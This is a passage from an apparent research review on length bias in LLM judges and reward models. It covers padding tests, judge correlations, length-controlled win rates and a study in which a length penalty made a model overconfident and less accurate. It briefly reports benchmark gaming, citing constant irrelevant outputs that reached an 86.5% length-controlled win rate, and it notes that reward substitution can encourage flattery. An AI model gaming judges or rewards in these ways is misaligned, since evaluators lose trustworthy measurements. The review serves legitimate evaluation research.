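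To check the judge, Weng and colleagues had a second model, Qwen3.5-397B, score the same answers without length control. It ranked the four trained models in the same order as GPT-4.1 did. On Hard Prompts, it put QGLAS 0.2 points behind training without a length fix. This result supports the claim that the two are close, but not the reversal. On Creative Writing, it put QGLAS 0.6 points ahead.

The researchers also had GPT-4.1 compare QGLAS directly with GRLC and GR³, whose total output was within about 3% of QGLAS's in length. On Hard Prompts, QGLAS scored 55.1 against GRLC and 58.7 against GR³, and on Creative Writing it scored 70.1 and 65.9, where 50 is a tie. It was ahead in all 12 comparisons across the three seeds. These results matter most for GRLC on Hard Prompts, because QGLAS's length-controlled lead there is only 0.4 points. Its lead over training without a fix is larger, and the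 researchers decline to call even that significant.

They did not compare QGLAS directly with the model trained without a length fix. If the shorter answers had won that comparison, the result would not have needed a length adjustment.

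## How much the judge itself favours long answers

A length coefficient is estimated from answers that differ in content as well as length, so it can't show how much a judge favours length itself. Researchers can test this directly by changing an answer and having the judge compare the two versions. If they add filler and the judge picks the longer version, the judge has a verbosity bias. If they cut needed content, a fair judge should pick the complete version, but so would a judge that favours length. The two tests therefore have to be interpreted together.

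### Padded and truncated answers

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, ran both tests on five judges. For the padding test, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote answers averaging 64 words to 50 questions, and expanded versions averaging 178 words that were supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. For the truncation test, Soumik cut 25 thorough answers at sentence boundaries, from an average of 485 words to 182.

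The padding score is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the longer answer minus the share in which it picks the shorter one. If there are no ties, a score of +0.44 means the judge picks the longer answer 72% of the time. The table gives the score for a minimal judging prompt, one with an instruction to reason step by step, and one that adds a scoring rubric and presents each pair in both orders. The last column is the share of truncation pairs in which the judge, given the minimal prompt, picked the complete answer.

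| Judge | Padding: minimal prompt | Step by step | Steps and rubric | Truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 0.88 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 0.96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 1.00 |

All five judges can recognize a complete answer, but with the minimal prompt only Llama and the two Gemini models also reward padding. With only 50 pairs, the 95% interval around a score near zero can be as wide as ±0.28, so GPT-4o and Claude may both be neutral, and the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are clearly positive.

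The padding test is also flawed, because in 16 of its 50 pairs the version meant to be longer came out shorter. Soumik kept these pairs and scored them by actual length, so in almost a third of the test the longer answer was the original. Some of the preference for the longer version may also be fair, since elaboration without new facts can make a 64-word answer easier to understand. The study's human annotators looked only at formatting, so their judgments don't rule this out.

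The judging prompt affects verbosity bias about as much as the judge model does. GPT-4o shifts from being neutral to clearly preferring the longer answer when it has to reason step by step, perhaps because looking for thoroughness makes the longer answer seem more thorough. AlpacaEval's judge outputs a single token, while Arena-Hard's first writes its own solution, so the same model could have a different verbosity bias on each benchmark.

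A judge's length bias also depends on the kind of padding. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added a fixed, generic string to answers in LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs designed to mislead judges. The measured bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, but only about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models. This agrees with the earlier finding that GPT-4 Turbo did not reward answers repeated three times, while Llama 3 8B was far more lenient. Capable judges mostly don't reward empty filler, but fluent elaboration is harder to recognize as padding and is probably closer to what preference training teaches a model to write.

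### Correlations near zero for 21 judges

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, reached a much more reassuring result. They tested 21 judges from nine providers on the 2,391 answer pairs in MT-Bench's human-vote dataset. Verbosity bias, which they define as the Pearson correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict, was below 0.011 for every judge. They recommend that people who validate judges stop treating verbosity bias as a main concern, at least with standard prompts for comparing pairs.

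All five of Soumik's judges are among the 21. Their correlations range from 0.0009 to 0.0035. Llama 3.3 70B, which has the highest padding score, has one of the lowest correlations, at 0.0011.

The two results don't strictly contradict each other. Soumik changed an answer's length while trying to keep its facts the same. Norman and colleagues compared answers by different models, which differ in quality as well as length, so a correlation mixes the effects of both.

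Suppose the longer answer is better in 40 of 100 pairs, the shorter one is better in the other 60, and all length differences are equal. A perfect judge picks the longer answer 40 times, which gives a correlation of −0.2. A judge with a verbosity bias might pick the longer answer in those 40 pairs and also in 10 pairs where the shorter one is better. It then picks the longer answer half the time, so the correlation is zero despite the bias.

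*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), a study of judges for tasks with images, avoids this problem when the correct choice is known. It defines length bias as the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is correct minus its accuracy when the shorter one is. In the example, the perfect judge gets 0 and the biased judge gets 100% − 83% = 17 points.

Cancellation of this kind could explain a zero for one judge. It hardly explains near-zero values for five judges whose padding scores run from −0.12 to +0.44, since the same pairs can't exactly offset five different biases. Perhaps quality differences in MT-Bench are usually large enough to decide the verdict, and better answers there are no longer than worse ones. That would be unusual, since human crowd workers in AlpacaEval's first version preferred the longer answer about 64% of the time, which corresponds to a correlation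 of about 0.28 if only the direction of the length difference counts.

The values are also closer together than expected. With 2,391 independent pairs, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.02, so some of the 21 judges should have landed well past 0.011 by chance alone, unless they erred in almost the same way. The calculation is worth repeating from the individual verdicts, which Norman and colleagues plan to release. They caution that they used one judging prompt and one definition of the bias, and they don't claim the bias is gone. They also switched off or limited the judges' reasoning where they could, and Soumik's results suggest that reasoning can increase the preference for longer answers.

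On medical questions, by contrast, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better (95% interval 1.20 to 1.43) and a higher rubric score. In six-turn medical conversations, the improvement was 3.00 places. The comparisons hold the question and judge fixed and account for which model wrote the answer, so stronger models writing longer answers can't explain the results. Longer medical answers may still cover more of what a patient needs to know, so the figures don't measure bias alone. Even so, the near-zero correlations on MT-Bench don't hold for every task.

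### Judges compared with people

A judge that likes length may still like it less than people do. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, modelled a judge's hidden score for an answer as

$$Z_{\text{judge}} = \beta\, Z_{\text{human}} + \gamma^\top X$$

where $Z_{\text{human}}$ is the score people would give and $X$ contains features such as length, tone and formatting. A negative $\gamma$ for length means that the judge gives length less credit than people do. They fitted the model to 2,780 human-rated answers from a benchmark called BigGen Bench and to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. The length coefficient was negative for all six main judges on both. For GPT-4 Turbo, AlpacaEval's judge, it was −0.49 on BigGen Bench.

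If GPT-4 Turbo already gives length too little weight, removing the effect of length should move the scores further from people's preferences. But Dubois and colleagues found that length control brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that they compared individual answers, while Dubois and colleagues compared whole models.

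Random errors by the judges may explain part of it. The model has no term for them and treats the judge's score as an exact function of the human score and the features. If people prefer longer answers and a judge makes mistakes unrelated to length, length helps predict the human vote even after the judge's score is known. In the regression, this looks as if the judge undervalues length. Consistent with this explanation, the coefficient on BigGen Bench is −0.83 for GPT-4.1-nano and −0.78 for Llama 3.1 8B, but only −0.39 for the stronger GPT-4.1.

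*DeepRepoQA* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about code, gives contrary evidence. Its judges scored answers under 100 words 4.85 points lower than people did, but answers of 100 to 300 words only 1.16 points lower. The gap between judge and human scores correlated with length at 0.179, so length explains about 3% of the variation in the gap. Random errors are less of a problem here because they tend to cancel when one score is subtracted from the other.

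At least one independent result suggests that people can like length more than GPT-4 Turbo does. In the AdapAlpaca tests, human raters marked concise answers down even further than the model did. People aren't a neutral standard either, as the lawyers in *JudgmentBench* showed when the longer answer became the shorter one. Whether to remove a preference that judges and people share therefore depends on what the score is for. Maia Polo and colleagues warn that removing it can make judges agree less with people.

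### Taste and content in the length coefficient

The length coefficient $\phi$ in AlpacaEval's regression can be split into the judge's taste for length itself and the value of the content that longer answers tend to contain:

$$\phi = \phi_{\text{taste}} + \phi_{\text{content}}$$

Only the first part is bias, so a fair score would keep the second part, $\phi_{\text{content}}$, and equal $\sigma(\theta + \phi_{\text{content}}\,t)$, where $\theta$ is the model term and $t$ is the scaled length difference. AlpacaEval sets both parts to zero because it can't estimate them separately.

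In the worked example from the AlpacaEval section, the long and shortened versions both get an adjusted rate of 40.1% with a coefficient of 0.8. The table shows what the fair scores would be if the fix removed useful content in proportion to length.

| Share of the coefficient that is taste | Long version | Shortened version | Real loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 40.1% | 40.1% | 0.0 |
| Half | 45.0% | 38.2% | 6.8 |
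| None | 50.0% | 36.4% | 13.6 |

If the judge has no verbosity bias, the raw win rates are fair, and the adjustment takes away 9.9 points that the long version deserves. It also hides the whole loss from shortening. A less biased judge therefore makes the raw win rate more trustworthy, but not the adjusted rate.

A judge that prefers brevity creates the opposite problem. Suppose $\phi_{\text{taste}}$ is −0.3 and the useful content in a model's longer answers is worth +0.3. The regression then finds a coefficient of zero and does not adjust the raw win rate. If a length fix removes only filler and moves the scaled difference from +0.5 to −0.2, the judge's taste alone raises the win rate from 36.6% to 41.6%. The fix appears to gain 5 points after length control, although the useful content is the same.

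Judges also have preferences that a length coefficient doesn't correct for. When Soumik showed the judges the same content as plain prose and in markdown, four of the five strongly preferred markdown, by 0.40 to 0.76 on the same scale as the padding score. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four picked the markdown version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators picked it 57% of the time. A length fix can therefore raise or lower a model's AlpacaEval score by changing how often the model uses lists and headings. Length control also doesn't ensure that high-scoring answers have relevant content. Zheng, Pang and colleagues report in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that constant outputs unrelated to the instructions reached an 86.5% length-controlled win rate.

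### Changing the judge

If an adjustment removes exactly the effect of the judge's preference for length, two judges that differ only in that preference should give the same adjusted scores. Their raw scores can still differ widely. In the examples above, a fix that removes only filler loses 13.6 points with a judge whose length preference is +0.8 and gains 5.0 with one whose preference is −0.3. Scoring the same answers with a second judge therefore shows whether a reported gain depends on the first judge. If the adjusted gain shrinks sharply or changes sign, at least part of the gain came from a judge's preferences. This check requires new judgments but no new answers.

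Agreement between judges is harder to interpret, because two judges that both favour long answers, or both favour short ones, will agree whether or not the preferred answer is better. Maia Polo and colleagues found that judges' biases overlapped considerably, and suggest that similar training data and methods are the cause. Weng and colleagues' second judge ranked the QGLAS models in the same order as GPT-4.1, which makes an error specific to GPT-4.1 less likely but does not rule out an error that both judges share.

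Adding more judges helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the effective number of independent votes among $n$ judges with error correlation $\rho$ gives

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

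The dependence was even stronger among accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers. In up to 28% of comparisons, one system looked significantly better only if the analysis ignored the shared errors. Yang, Hou and Yang likewise found that juries from several model families did worse than expected if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the best single judge outperformed the panel because majority voting diluted its verdicts with weaker, redundant ones.

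Choosing judges with different measured preferences is therefore better than adding judges at random. For a length fix, the hardest test is a judge that rewards padding, such as Llama 3.3 70B in Soumik's test. If that judge prefers the shorter answers without any adjustment, a bias towards short answers can't be the reason. A win only with Claude Sonnet 4 and the minimal prompt would be weaker evidence, because that judge may favour short answers. The padding test should use the same judging prompt as the benchmark, since Claude's score changed sign when the prompt changed.

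## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

A length correction can shorten a model's answers and still make them worse, because training may then favour another feature that the reward model scores highly. In a reinforcement learning example from *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026), a model trained under a strong length penalty wrote shorter answers, but it also got more trivia questions wrong and stated higher confidence in its answers. AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate measures neither change directly.

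### Three penalty strengths

The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open chatbot, on prompts from UltraFeedback. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, of up to 256 tokens each, and training made answers with above-average rewards more likely. The reward was the score from a separate reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, minus a length penalty:

$$\tilde R(x,y) = R_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - \lambda\,\frac{|y|}{100}$$

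With a strength $\lambda$ of 8, an extra 50 tokens lowered an answer's score by 4 points. The researchers trained four models, each with a different random seed, at strengths of 0, 4 and 8.

They then asked each model 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with free-form answers, and had it state the probability that its answer was right. The table shows averages over the four seeds.

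| | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy across groups of questions with similar stated confidence. The AUROC is the probability that the model states more confidence in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean its confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

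Without a penalty, accuracy and confidence stayed about the same, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the damage. With the strong penalty, all four TriviaQA measures became significantly worse. The 95% interval for accuracy runs from 29% to 52%, so the size of the drop is uncertain. MMLU accuracy did not fall, but that test only requires the model to pick a letter. The model's tendency to abandon correct answers when a user questions them did not change significantly.

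The length penalty made the model more overconfident, mostly by lowering its accuracy. The gap between the model's average stated confidence and its accuracy grew from 24 points without a penalty to 43 points with the strong penalty. Of that 19-point increase, 15 points came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher stated confidence.

Training without a penalty lengthened answers by 12 tokens. The weaker penalty brought them back to about their original length, and the evidence that it did harm is borderline. The strong penalty made them 11% shorter than before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that pushing a model below its original length can damage it, but weaker evidence that a penalty that only prevents growth can. Lamparth and colleagues attribute the borderline results to having only four seeds, and the estimates point in the same direction at both strengths.

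### Why removing a reward for length changes other features

One likely explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, because a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" adds tokens. Reward models also already penalize hedged answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models and found that their accuracy at picking the correct answer dropped by an average of 22.6% when that answer expressed uncertainty.

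This argument also holds more generally, because the best possible policy described in the section on R-DPO weights the reference model's answers by $e^{\tilde R/\beta}$. A reward for length therefore also favours whatever tends to come with length in those answers, such as caveats, and removing the reward removes this indirect effect.

The effect has a simple formula if the reward is a weighted sum of features and the features are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Removing a length reward of weight $a$ changes the average of another feature $j$ by

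$$\Delta_j = -\frac{a\,\rho_j}{\beta}$$

where $\rho_j$ is the correlation between length and that feature in the reference model's answers. Suppose that $a$ and $\beta$ are both 1. If longer answers tend to be less confident, with a correlation of −0.5, then removing the length reward raises average confidence by half a standard deviation. If longer answers also tend to be more accurate, with a correlation of +0.25, accuracy falls by a quarter of a standard deviation. The rewards for confidence and accuracy themselves have not changed.

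Length does correlate with other unwanted features in real answers. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 responses by eight models to Reddit posts. Other Reddit users had judged each poster to be at fault. Responses that sided with the poster were 124.5 characters shorter (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for model and post. A length penalty could therefore encourage flattery as well as overconfidence, although the trained models showed no such effect in the pushback test.

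The experiment does not show that the reward for confidence caused the damage. The researchers did not measure whether the reward model favoured confidence more strongly among the trained models' answers. They also did not count refusals, which could also have lowered TriviaQA accuracy, though they think an increase in refusals is unlikely. They tested only one chatbot, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

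In an earlier experiment, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, Miao and colleagues found a different side effect of the same kind of penalty. The penalized models' win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining fault was that they refused too often. But Miao and colleagues only gave examples of the refusals and did not compare how often penalized and unpenalized models refused.

### Success, substitution, overcorrection and no effect

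Lamparth and colleagues classify a fix by comparing models trained with and without it. They check whether the true quality of the answers changed and whether the average of any other unwanted feature changed.

| True quality | Other unwanted features unchanged | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Contaminated success |
| The same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
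| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

They count the strong penalty as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy to measure true quality and treating stated confidence as the other unwanted feature. Accuracy fell much more than confidence changed, but the 4-point rise in confidence distinguishes this result from overcorrection. Someone who regards that rise as a by-product of worse answers could reasonably call it overcorrection.

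The definition also counts reductions in an unwanted feature. A length fix that improved answers and made a model less overconfident would still be a contaminated success, although in practice the direction of the change matters.

### Scores on a fixed set of answers

The paper's main theorem concerns tests that use a fixed set of answers, which the paper calls the audit distribution. Many benchmarks for reward models work this way, measuring how often the model gives the higher score to the better of two existing answers.

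The theorem states that no score computed only from such a set can always distinguish success, contaminated success, substitution and overcorrection, even if the score uses the true quality of every answer in the set. The proof varies only the reference model and keeps the fixed set, the reward, the fix and $\beta$ the same. The table adapts the proof to length, confidence and accuracy, with $\beta$ and every reward weight set to 1. The table's correlations are those in each reference model's own answers.

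| Length and confidence | Length and accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every row has the same score on the fixed set because every row uses the same set and the same two versions of the reward. Only the trained models differ. If length is uncorrelated with both other features, the fix doesn't affect either, and the score on the fixed set is again the same.

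The proof assumes that training reaches the best possible policy, that the features and rewards are bounded, and that the fixed set differs from the reference model's own answers. The impossibility no longer applies if researchers sample the test answers from the reference model and know $\beta$, because they can then reweight those answers to estimate what the trained model would write. This estimate becomes unreliable if training favours answers that the reference model rarely gives.

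The theorem establishes that a fixed-set score can miss a failure. It gives no estimate of how often length fixes fail.

### What the theorem means for AlpacaEval

The paper's abstract lists win rates among the scores that cannot separate the outcomes, but this refers to win rates on a fixed set of answers. AlpacaEval fixes only the prompts, and the tested model writes new answers to them. Lamparth and colleagues explicitly say the theorem does not cover the length-controlled win rate or Chatbot Arena, so it is no reason to dismiss a rise in length-controlled win rate after DPO with a length fix.

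A second theorem shows that researchers can tell the outcomes apart if they have answers from the models trained with and without the fix, the change in true quality between them, and the change in every other feature they consider unwanted. The length-controlled win rate can at most estimate the change in quality. It gives no separate figure for confidence, flattery or formatting, though formatting alone can move a judge's score.

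The estimate of quality may also be wrong. If a judge prefers confident answers and misses their errors, substitution can raise the win rate, and AlpacaEval's length adjustment would not correct for that. The researchers report no AlpacaEval results for the penalized models, so we don't know whether the length-controlled rate would have fallen along with TriviaQA accuracy.

They recommend measuring correctness, length, confidence and flattery in the trained model's answers, and repeating the test with at least two reference models. Even then, a good result would rule out substitution only among the features measured.

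### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training and found that none reported enough evidence to establish success by this standard. Five had at least one setting in which true quality fell, two of them in the researchers' own re-tests. Twelve others reported higher quality in the trained model's answers but did not track the other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of those answers. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained model's answers were.

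The surveyed length fixes for DPO are R-DPO, SimPO, SamPO (Lu and colleagues) and LMPO (the length-controlled margin method of Li, Xia and colleagues). A missing measurement doesn't mean substitution occurred. Park and colleagues' gains at equal average length and the SimPO model's climb in Chatbot Arena are still evidence of better answers, but neither result shows whether the models became more confident when wrong.

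The experiment is most relevant to R-DPO, which starts from the same kind of per-token penalty. The side effects may differ, though, because R-DPO learns from existing preference pairs, while the experiment used reinforcement learning on new answers.

The impossibility theorem is about changes made directly to a reward, so it does not formally cover these four methods, which change the training loss. Lamparth and colleagues expect its conclusion to hold for them too. The sufficient test applies either way, because it only compares the two trained models' answers.

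### Correcting rewards and scores with similar regressions

A second type of length fix leaves the training loss alone and corrects the reward model's scores. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, assume that a score is the sum of true quality and a bias that depends only on length:

$$r(x,y) = r^*(x,y) + b(|y|)$$

To estimate the bias, they use a locally weighted regression, which finds the typical reward $\hat r$ for answers near each length. They then subtract the expected difference from the reward model's margin between two answers:

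$$\hat\Delta^* = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) - \big[\hat r(|y_1|) - \hat r(|y_2|)\big]$$

For example, if answers of about 2,000 characters typically score 3.0 and answers of about 1,000 score 2.2, the correction subtracts 0.8 from the longer answer's lead over the shorter one.

This is right only if longer answers are no better on average than shorter ones, as the method assumes. If the extra 1,000 characters typically add useful content worth 0.3, the correct deduction is 0.5.

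To test the method in training, Huang and colleagues generated five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, used the corrected rewards to choose preferred and rejected answers, and trained models with DPO. The length-controlled win rate improved for all four combinations of language model and reward model.

This validation may be partly circular. The reward correction removes the average benefit of length, including the benefit of any useful content that comes with it, so training can teach the model to leave that content out. AlpacaEval's regression can then hide the loss, as it hid a loss of 6.8 points in the earlier worked example.

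The two regressions are still separate. One uses a reward model's scores for the training answers, and the other uses GPT-4 Turbo's judgments of the trained model's answers, so correcting the reward does not guarantee a higher win rate. A gain can still reflect better answers, but it isn't an independent check on the assumption that length adds no value. To check that, researchers need a measure that does not adjust for length.

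Huang and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. On RewardBench, a set of 2,985 answer pairs with known preferences, the correction raised the accuracy of 33 reward models by an average of 3.11 points, with individual changes ranging from a loss of 1.02 to a gain of 9.22. A simple penalty of 0.001 per character raised accuracy by an average of 2.18 points, so much of the benefit did not depend on the regression. But RewardBench is a fixed set of answers, so the impossibility theorem applies to these gains.

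### Checking a length correction against correct answers

Fein and colleagues tested a length correction on questions with known answers. For each problem in GSM8K, they collected an incorrect solution (184 words on average), a concise correct one (171 words) and a verbose correct one (477 words). A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the incorrect one equally often, whether the correct one is concise or verbose.

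The five reward models erred in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa usually preferred the correct solution when it was verbose, but was near chance when the correct solution was concise. Several newer models sometimes preferred a concise wrong solution to a verbose correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

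The correction changes the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a list of numbers $\mathbf h$. The researchers averaged this representation over verbose correct solutions and over concise correct solutions, and took the difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, as the direction $\mathbf p$. They then removed that component from every answer's representation:

$$\mathbf h' = \mathbf h - (\mathbf p^\top \mathbf h)\,\mathbf p$$

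Both groups contain only correct solutions to the same problems, so correctness should contribute little to the direction. Removing the direction narrowed the accuracy gap between verbose and concise solutions without lowering accuracy on the concise ones. For several of the newer models, the correction had to raise the rewards of long correct solutions, so the improvement did not come from favouring short answers. The test uses no length-adjusted win rate, so it avoids the circularity problem.

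### Two corrections tested on new selections

The GSM8K test also used fixed answers, so it could not show what happens when the corrected reward model chooses among new answers. Lamparth and colleagues tested this for both corrections with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes several answers to a prompt and the reward model picks the one it scores highest.

On AlpacaEval prompts, post-hoc calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled answers to all prompts. But a reward model compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table shows the within-prompt correlations for each reward model. The last two columns show the length-controlled win rate of each corrected model's picks against the original model's picks, so 50% means no change.

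| Reward model | Original correlation | Calibrated | Direction removed | Win rate, calibrated | Win rate, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Ai2 Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

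Calibration made all three Skywork models favour shorter answers to the same prompt. This can happen when prompts that call for long answers also tend to receive high rewards. Suppose reward rises by 3 points per 1,000 characters across all prompts, but by only 1 point among answers to the same prompt. Subtracting the overall trend leaves a penalty of 2 points per 1,000 characters when the reward model compares answers to the same prompt.

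Calibration significantly lowered the win rate for two reward models and raised it for two others. On GSM8K, the Ai2 model picked correct answers 67.9% of the time after calibration, compared with 71.5% before. The researchers used the default calibration strength and did not tune it for each reward model.

Removing the length direction moved the within-prompt correlation closer to zero for all five models and raised the win rate for four. GSM8K accuracy rose from 32.8% to 36.4% with the DeBERTa model and changed by at most 0.2 points with the others. Lamparth and Fein led both papers, so the better results for their method need independent replication. The test also did not measure confidence or other unwanted features in the selected answers, and selecting answers is a weaker form of optimization than training on the reward.

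The Ai2 model is the exception. After the correction, its choices won only 46.2% of comparisons, while its GSM8K accuracy fell only from 71.5% to 71.3%. This model had a slight preference for shorter answers, and the correction nearly removed it. The newly chosen answers may really have been worse on AlpacaEval's more varied prompts. They were also probably longer, and if so, AlpacaEval's regression may have deducted too much for their length.
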